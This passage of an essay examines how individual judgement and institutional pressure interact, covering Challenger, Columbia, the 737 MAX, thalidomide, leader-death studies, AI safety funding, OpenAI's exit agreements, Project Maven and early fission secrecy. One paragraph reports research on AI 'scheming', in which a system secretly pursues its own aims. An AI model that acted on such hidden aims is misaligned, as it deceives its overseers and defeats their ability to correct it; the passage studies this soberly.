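Several people could have prevented the launch that night with a sentence or a telephone call, which is a strong objection to any purely structural account. Hardy had said that he would not overrule Thiokol, so if Lund or Mason had held to the company's first recommendation, Challenger would probably have stayed on the ground. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, testified that he alone decided not to pass the matter up the chain of command, although his deputy, Judson Lovingood,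 had advised him to pass it up. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, so Lovingood's advice, which he gave before the launch, is stronger evidence.

Not everyone who resisted had that sort of power. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay while his colleagues conferred, and later said that he had refused to sign the launch recommendation. Kilminster signed it in Utah instead and faxed it over. The launch required Thiokol's consent, but the men who controlled that consent were in Utah, and McDonald could not withhold it by refusing to sign. Robert Ebeling, the engineer who called the first meeting that day, also opposed launching but did not confront the managers that evening. Ten years later he said on television that he should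 have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

It is harder to say whether one firm manager would have prevented a later disaster as well as this one. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from the earlier flights that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. A delay would have given that crew much better odds. But at 2 percent per flight, another 25 launches with the same joint would have had a 40 percent chance of at least one such failure. Engineers were already working on a stronger joint, and a delay might have given them enough time to finish it, but it would not have changed the reviews that had let the danger grow.

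### The same pattern with different people

NASA redesigned the joint and replaced many of its managers. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its wing 82 seconds after launch. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle returned two weeks later, and another seven astronauts died.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had been falling off the shuttle's external tank for years. On about a tenth of the flights for which pictures exist, it came from the same part of the tank as on Columbia's last flight. The design did not allow for this, but NASA came to treat it as a maintenance problem because shuttles kept returning with only damaged tiles. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need", which was very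 hard to do without the photographs. As with Challenger in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

The Board held that individuals remain accountable for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems by dismissing or transferring people. Different managers had repeated the pattern after 17 years and 87 flights without a similar loss. NASA had carried out many of the reforms recommended after Challenger, then undone them as budgets tightened, cutting safety staff along with other employees. The Board expected the vigilance that followed its own report to fade in the same way.

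This is good evidence for a structural explanation, because many of the pressures remained after most of the people had changed. It isn't independent evidence for Vaughan's theory, though. The NASA volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The rejected requests and the cuts to safety staff are matters of record, but another author might have given more weight to the managers' judgement.

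The pressures did not make an accident certain, either. Vaughan compared NASA with American air traffic control, which also had tight schedules and too little money from Congress, but stayed safe. In 2004 controllers from two radar facilities around Boston moved together into a new building, where they could not hear each other properly and supervisors could not reach the screens quickly. The controllers were unionised and had had a legal right since the 1990s to help design changes to their work. They and their managers rearranged the room, redivided the airspace and retrained one another. The comparison is imperfect because aeroplanes are standard machines and the shuttle was experimental, but it suggests that a shortage of money does less damage where the people who notice a problem have the authority to fix it.

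### The Boeing 737 MAX

Much of the pressure on NASA came from tight budgets and schedules. Boeing was under pressure from its rival Airbus, which had launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aeroplane handled in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command.

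The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the rivalry affected engineering choices. Airlines wanted an aeroplane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aeroplane if regulators required any. Anything that made MCAS look like a major new system made that requirement more likely. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and most pilots did not know it existed. The aeroplane had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

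In December 2015 a Boeing engineer questioned the MCAS software's reliance on a single sensor. Others raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Boeing dismissed the concerns or did too little about them. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, both involving a faulty sensor, killed 346 people.

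The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, had the legal power to refuse approval, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. One of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It let the aeroplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In a draft review, the FAA found no breach of the regulations, which the Committee took as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

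The Committee's report, written by Democratic staff, judges Boeing and the regulator harshly, but it also describes what individual pilots did. The day before the first crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aeroplane. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would disable it, and his advice saved the flight. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log, and the next crew faced the fault without knowing it.

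Rivalry with Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry and wanted to avoid new training, but it does not fully explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing's tanker for the US Air Force had a version of MCAS that compared two sensors, and after the crashes Boeing changed the 737 MAX to do the same. The company could have afforded that precaution from the start, so the people who dismissed the engineers' questions are part of the explanation.

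### Frances Kelsey and the power to wait

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration in August 1960. The next month the drug company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application looked like an easy case for a beginner. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the company's evidence of safety was weak and that many of its clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies.

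Under a 1938 law, the company could start selling the drug if the agency did nothing for 60 days. But the law also required the company to show that the drug was safe, and a reviewer who found the application incomplete could send it back. Each new submission started another 60 days. Kelsey sent the application back repeatedly. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell to explain it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times, but her superiors supported her.

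In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its US application the following March. Around 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

Kelsey's evidence in early 1961 was hardly stronger than Boisjoly's in January 1986. Both had a reasonable worry but no proof. Kelsey could legally delay approval because too little was known, while Boisjoly had to convince people who treated the lack of proof as permission to continue. She was also freer to object because Merrell was not her employer's customer, as NASA was for Boisjoly's employer. The FAA's reviewers formally had a similar power to Kelsey's, but many of the people who did the checking were paid by Boeing.

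The American cases show the limits of her power. The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials with little supervision, and Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over a thousand doctors. Some of the 17 children were born to women who had taken these tablets. Congress partly addressed this in October 1962 by ending automatic approval and tightening the rules for trials.

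Another reviewer might well have approved the drug. Canada approved thalidomide and allowed its sale until March 1962, although its rules were different too. Kelsey was also lucky in one respect. She first suspected that the drug damaged nerves, not unborn children, and delay helped because evidence kept arriving from other countries. It would have helped much less if the United States had been the only country using the drug.

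### When national leaders die

Cases like these are chosen because something dramatic happened. To find out how much leaders matter in general, researchers need many changes of leader that were not a response to how things were going. For example, voters often remove a president because the economy is weak, so the successor may have had nothing to do with any improvement that follows.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken solved this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents. They had suitable growth figures for 57 such deaths since the Second World War, and compared the five years before each death with the five years after. Some successors would be better and others worse, so the average change in growth could be zero even if leaders mattered a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed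 by more than usual in either direction.

In their model, if leaders make no difference, the change between two averages over *T* years has a variance of

2σ² / *T*,

where σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth. If leaders do matter, the variance rises by

2*v*²(1 − ρ),

where *v* is how much leaders differ in their effect on growth and ρ is how closely a successor resembles the leader who died. Suppose growth normally varies by 4 percentage points from year to year, and leaders' effects differ by 1.5. Without any leader effect, the typical change over five-year periods would be about 2.5 points. With one, and with successors unlike their predecessors, it would be about 3.3. The difference is impossible to see in a single country but detectable across dozens of deaths.

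Jones and Olken found that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect came from autocracies, and was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain the ruler. They found no clear effect when democratic leaders died.

Their explanation is that an autocrat can turn personal beliefs into policy, while a democratic leader needs other people's agreement. Under the formula, the difference could also arise because democratic leaders are easier to replace. If a democratic leader's deputy comes from the same party with the same programme, ρ is close to 1 and the death changes little. An autocrat's death may also bring a struggle for power or a new regime, so some of the change in growth may come from the upheaval. The study measures how much leaders differ, but not which of them meant well.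 William Easterly and Steven Pennings found in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that a country's growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what that leader contributed. Well-meaning rulers can also do great damage when they lack constraints.

### When managers and owners change

Companies change leaders much more often than countries do. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who had each worked at two or more of roughly 600 large American firms. If the same practices, such as borrowing heavily or buying other companies, appeared at both firms after a manager arrived, the manager was a plausible cause. Bertrand and Schoar first accounted for lasting differences between firms, the year, and factors such as firm size. Adding who the managers were then increased the share of the variation in firms' practices that they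 could explain by a little over four percentage points on average.

That is a modest share, and managers may not be responsible for all of it. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a chief executive known for cutting costs. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). They found that company policy changed unusually after departures that boards had brought about, but not after chief executives left because of death, illness or normal retirement. Some of what looks like a manager's personal style is therefore the result of firms choosing managers who suit their existing plans.

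A change of owner is another test, because the building and many of the staff stay the same while the financial targets change. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied patients at more than 1,600 American nursing homes that such firms bought between 2000 and 2017. Comparing raw death rates would be misleading, because the homes tended to admit healthier patients after a purchase.

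The researchers instead used how far patients lived from a home owned by private equity. Patients usually choose a home nearby, so those who live closer to such a home are more likely to enter it, for reasons that should have little to do with health. Suppose they are 10 percentage points more likely to enter it and 0.17 points more likely to die within 90 days. If distance affects deaths only through the choice of home, entering one raises the risk by 0.17 / 0.10, or 1.7 points, for patients whose choice depended on distance. A 2021 version of the study estimated that private equity ownership increased 90-day deaths by about 10 percent among short-stay patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, or some 20,000 extra deaths over twelve years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, the version published in 2024, estimated an 11 percent increase. Nurse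 staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

The main weakness is the assumption about distance. If private equity firms bought nursing homes in places where patients' health was getting worse for other reasons, the estimate would wrongly count that decline as an effect of ownership. The estimate also applies only to short-stay patients whose choice of home depended on where they lived. Sean Huang and John Bowblis used a similar method for long-stay residents in Ohio and found no clear difference in quality. If the larger study is right, many nurses who wanted to look after their patients as well as before had fewer colleagues to help them. That study can't show how much of the harm came from new targets and how much from new managers, since a purchase often brings both.

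### Free hands and vetoes

A person's qualities are most likely to affect results when few people can overrule that person, as with the autocrats in Jones and Olken's study. Good and bad judgment both matter more in that position. A veto only lets a person block things. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without anyone else's agreement, but she could not have made a drug company invent a safer sedative.

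Giving several people a veto can be a strong protection even if none of them is especially brave, because one refusal is enough. If four officials could each stop a launch, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of doing so after hearing the engineers' case, the chance that at least one would stop it is 76 percent. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers who knew of the danger could not stop it, and most of the people who had that power, including the launch director, never heard the engineers' case.

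Vetoes can also do harm. When an official holds back a useful medicine, the people who die waiting for it rarely know whom to blame. A veto also works only if its holder is in a position to use it. The boards of some AI companies have had a comparable power, at least formally. Most people in a large organisation have neither a veto nor the freedom to act as they choose. A kind nurse in an understaffed home or a careful engineer outside the managers' meeting may keep every good intention, and it will barely show in the figures.

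## Funding, careers and standing among researchers

Researchers usually have more freedom than nurses or engineers to choose what they work on, and many choose a subject because they hope to do some good. But they need funding and jobs, and most want their colleagues' respect. The best measurements of how these pressures affect their findings come from medicine, where companies and independent bodies often pay for similar studies.

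### Drug trials and their sponsors

In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The data on side effects were too sparse to show whether the two groups differed.

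Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies on standard measures of bias. They found no difference in whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, followed them up properly and reported all the outcomes they had planned to. The industry-sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tools cannot explain.

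A study can pass every such check and still favour its sponsor. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against a weak dose of an old one. It assigns patients at random, keeps them all in the trial and honestly reports that the new drug works better. The choice of comparison biased the trial before the first patient enrolled. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions, study design, selective reporting and "spin" among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. The Cochrane data showed some sign of spin, since conclusions matched results less often in the industry-sponsored studies.

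Some of the gap may come from how companies choose which drugs to test, rather than from bias. Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, and a company that has spent years on a drug may be good at judging whether it deserves a large trial. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. A second funder may have restrained the sponsor, or public funders may prefer to test drugs whose value is less certain.

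Sponsors don't always gain from exaggeration. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without company money. A plausible reason is that a company loses a great deal if inflated animal results lead it to pay for human trials that fail. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached a conclusion in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others, although that difference could be due to chance.

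### Questions that nobody asks

In the painkiller example, funding can bias both the answers researchers reach and the questions they ask. Other scientists can catch a wrong answer by repeating the study. But if nobody compares the new painkiller with a proper dose of the old one, there is no wrong answer to catch, and every published paper may be correct.

Neglected questions are hard to count, but Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found an indirect way to detect them. They studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely, much as Jones and Olken studied national leaders who died in office. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield. Researchers who had never worked with the deceased scientist published more, by 8.6 percent on average according to the working-paper version.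 Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while that person was alive. This can happen without anyone suppressing their ideas. A young scientist may work on something else because she expects a panel of the leader's admirers to reject her grant application, even if the leader is sincere and never hears of her.

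The effect is modest. The American Economic Association reports that the subfields grew by about 7 percent overall, and quotes Azoulay as saying, "It's not a revolution." The collaborators' decline suggests that stars sustain much research as well as discouraging some. But a dominant figure might matter more in a small field with few funders than in these large fields with many.

### Who pays for AI safety research

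AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, is a small field with few funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest maintained by the grant-making platform Manifund, gives these estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $409 million | $1 billion |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | $0 | $250 million |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $200 million |
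| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million |
| **Astralis Foundation** | no figure | $100 million |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35 million | $64 million |
| **All others in the table** | about $32 million | about $138 million |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On these figures, it supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and would supply about 54 percent in 2026. Both shares are rough because some money appears twice when funders give through one another, and Coefficient's billion also covers other catastrophic risks. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

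There are fewer large donors than funders. Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the rest. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that concentration should be judged by how much recipients depend on a single funder. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can apply elsewhere, but a research group that has grown to fifty people on Coefficient's money would struggle to replace that funding.

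The second-largest funder in 2026 may be the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. This resembles a drug company paying for drug trials, although the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI safety and related work by November 2026. To try to avoid the same conflict of interest, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would give any shares it acquires in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants would not depend on those companies' success.

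Frontier AI companies also employ a large part of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, such as policy. The analysis includes Google DeepMind but omits OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as a commenter pointed out. According to Mentat, the columnist Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that four leading companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4 percent of their workforce.

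Adding the two estimates suggests that frontier companies employ about a quarter of everyone in AI safety. If all 373 of their safety employees do technical work, the companies employ nearly two-fifths of the technical researchers. The true shares could differ somewhat, because the estimates use different definitions and may both include DeepMind's staff.

### The culture of the field

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, researched people in AI safety while at Princeton. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), she and her colleagues examine the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. For example, a student might read about the dangers of AI in a campus group, choose a career to reduce them, join a company that builds language models and read safety papers on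 the group's favourite forums.

Ahmed said in an interview for Overthink's *Episode 101* that many people in the field had studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy and had read the same few books. They also built quickly on one another's unreviewed papers because they thought the problem was urgent.

This account is useful for explaining how a belief can spread, but it doesn't establish whether the belief is false, since people also learn true things from their friends. Nor does it show how much of the agreement comes from socialisation rather than selection, since people who already fear AI may be the ones who join. Ahmed is not a neutral observer, as she told Overthink that many researchers contest this work as pseudoscientific and fearmongering.

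People inside the field have defended some of these habits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said recruiting people he already knew was much easier because he would have to vet a stranger. These reasons are sensible, but the habits also make it harder for outsiders to correct the field's mistakes. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

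Other insiders share the critics' worries. People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, said the field had been too insular, had relied too much on theory and had fuelled a race by supporting the leading AI companies. They disagreed about which mistakes mattered most.

Transformer also describes a 2025 paper about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper takes the danger seriously but warns that researchers might repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes half a century earlier and read too much into the animals' behaviour. A researcher who is frightened of AI may be too quick to conclude that a system is scheming. This bias opposes a company's commercial interest in making customers feel safe. The two need not cancel out, because fear may lead researchers to exaggerate a danger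 they study closely, while commercial interest keeps them from studying a different danger at all.

### Pay, shares and access to models

The most direct evidence of an incentive effect concerns publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected a refusal asked themselves, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" As with the star scientists, the work is never started. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both accounts are anonymous recollections from one company, and they don't show how many projects researchers abandoned.

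Owning shares in the company could also affect a researcher's judgement, but how much depends on the question. Suppose she owns shares worth $2 million. Publishing a result that lowers the company's value by 1 percent would cost her $20,000, which she can probably afford. If she is deciding whether to support a law that would halve the company's value, she stands to lose $1 million. We should therefore expect shares to distort people's views less on a technical detail than on whether the company should slow down.

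Access to models is another incentive. Many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Transformer adds that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. Outside researchers who depend on a company for access also have a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody there has made a threat.

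Funders and senior researchers can make a subject fashionable. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 about why academics had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But researchers may also have chosen it because it looked promising. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work, so at least a company with its own money could depart from the fashion.

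Salaries could influence which researchers join AI companies. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who refuses to work for an AI company because she thinks it is wrong gives up the money and perhaps the access. Those who join will tend to be people who already thought joining was right, and doubters may leave early, like the Anthropic researcher who told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned before any of his shares vested. Safety researchers inside these companies might therefore be more optimistic than those outside, even if nobody had changed anyone's mind.

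Donors select among non-profit groups. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation, that would be about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that donors who share friends, information and a financial interest in one company will tend to support similar groups, even if none of them intends to reward loyalty.

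Small differences in funding would compound. Suppose two groups of equal size study AI risk, one friendly to the companies and one hostile. If donations let the friendly group grow by 30 percent a year and the hostile one by 10 percent, the friendly group will employ 70 percent of the combined staff after five years. Someone who then surveyed the researchers would find that most trusted the companies, even though nobody had become more trusting.

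This has not yet happened, and *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* acknowledges that some Anthropic employees may fund the company's critics and that governments are spending more on AI safety. Some groups also limit which gifts they accept. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from employees of such companies when the publication Transformer asked.

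The evidence for socialisation is the weakest. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live, work and spend their free time with people from the AI companies, so beliefs have plenty of opportunity to spread, but this doesn't show that they do. A better test would be to track people's views before and after they join a company. MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, now admits nearly as small a share of its applicants as Harvard does, so a study could also compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, and see whose opinions changed.

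### Leaving and speaking out

A researcher who keeps their views despite these pressures may still be unable to share them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign even though he believed refusing would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth.

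Agreements that stripped departing researchers of their shares if they criticized the company were a far stronger incentive to stay silent than ordinary share ownership. A researcher with $2 million in shares could lose all of them over a single critical remark. The silence also distorts what outsiders know. If twenty people leave a company over safety and eighteen sign such an agreement, the public hears two complaints and may reasonably assume that only a few people were unhappy.

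OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo's refusal, together with a reporter's work and leaked documents, had changed the rule for everybody. He kept his shares in the end, but he could not have known that he would when he refused.

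On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements to silence criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal.

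Legal protection has improved since then, though unevenly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars large AI developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, if their job is to assess or manage safety risks. It also requires an anonymous channel for such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger may have less protection. Senators also introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, which EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture* lists as not yet enacted.

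These rules give employees more freedom to raise a warning because they would lose less by doing so. The rules do not require a company to act on the warning, and they can do little for someone who fears that no other AI company will hire a known complainer.

### Google and Project Maven

Employees have sometimes changed a company's decision. In 2017 Google began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google said its work was for non-offensive purposes, but many employees feared the technology would help the military choose targets. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned.

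On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In October Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles.

The objectors faced little financial pressure. Google was extremely profitable and could afford to lose the contract, and its engineers could find well-paid jobs elsewhere. The company could have filled a dozen vacancies in weeks, but it could not ignore thousands of unhappy engineers while competing with rivals to hire more. OpenAI's staff had similar leverage in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

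The protest ended Google's part in Project Maven and for several years limited what the company would sell. It did not keep this use of AI from the military, because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. At most, the protest delayed the work or made it more expensive. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

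Later protesters had less success. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By then technology companies had been cutting staff for more than a year, and far fewer people took part. Two protests are too few to show which difference mattered most, but engineers have more influence when a company is short of them. Some AI companies also compete for researchers who care about safety, which gives those researchers influence only if they are willing to leave.

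### What 272 experts think about competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 people who worked on AI risks or had published on them. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics". It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's reasons.

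Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one. They gave it an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, which tied it for the highest rating with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

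The estimate fell by more than half, to about 7 percent, if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was a proportionally larger fall than the one for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5 percent to 12. The experts apparently saw competition as a strong pressure that could still be changed. Saeri and colleagues caution that they left the efforts vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

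None of this is strong evidence on whether competition causes harm, because the survey's definition of competitive dynamics already described a race as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts were estimating the damage from something they had been told was harmful, and nobody asked them to compare the same companies with and without rivals.

The 68 opinions were also not independent, because the experts read one another's reasons between rounds and many had probably read the same papers beforehand. If they all took their view from the same few arguments, their agreement adds little to those arguments. Only nine members of the whole panel said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few had recently watched such a company make a decision under pressure. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than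 other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

Despite competitive pressure, the panel assigned the most responsibility for nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and much less to the public.

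## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The physicists who studied uranium in 1939 worried about grants and publishing before their rivals, much as AI researchers do now. Historians can trace the effects of these pressures over decades because many participants left letters and memoirs, and governments have since opened some of their files.

### Szilard's plan for secrecy

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared something like this since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard, who was living in New York without a job or a home, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

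Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming there would be one. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his fission work and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed the idea had been dropped, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

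Joliot's team in Paris had not yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard and his friends therefore tried again to delay publication. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted the majority's decision, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. On 31 March one of Szilard's friends cabled the proposal to Paris. Joliot's team replied that it was very reasonable but came too late, and a week after the first cable Joliot gave his final answer that he would publish.

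His team later recalled several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. If others published first, his team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be leaking anyway.

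Competition explains much of this, but so do a missing cable, a mistaken news release and Fermi's silence. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Keeping the secret for long would have been harder. If six laboratories had to stay silent and each was 90 percent reliable, the secret would have had only a 53 percent chance of holding. The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. It was too high, but it led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries soon had official research programmes.

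### The graphite measurement

A year later Szilard had more success at keeping results secret. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had decided in 1939 that secrecy was hopeless, now asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and Fermi did.

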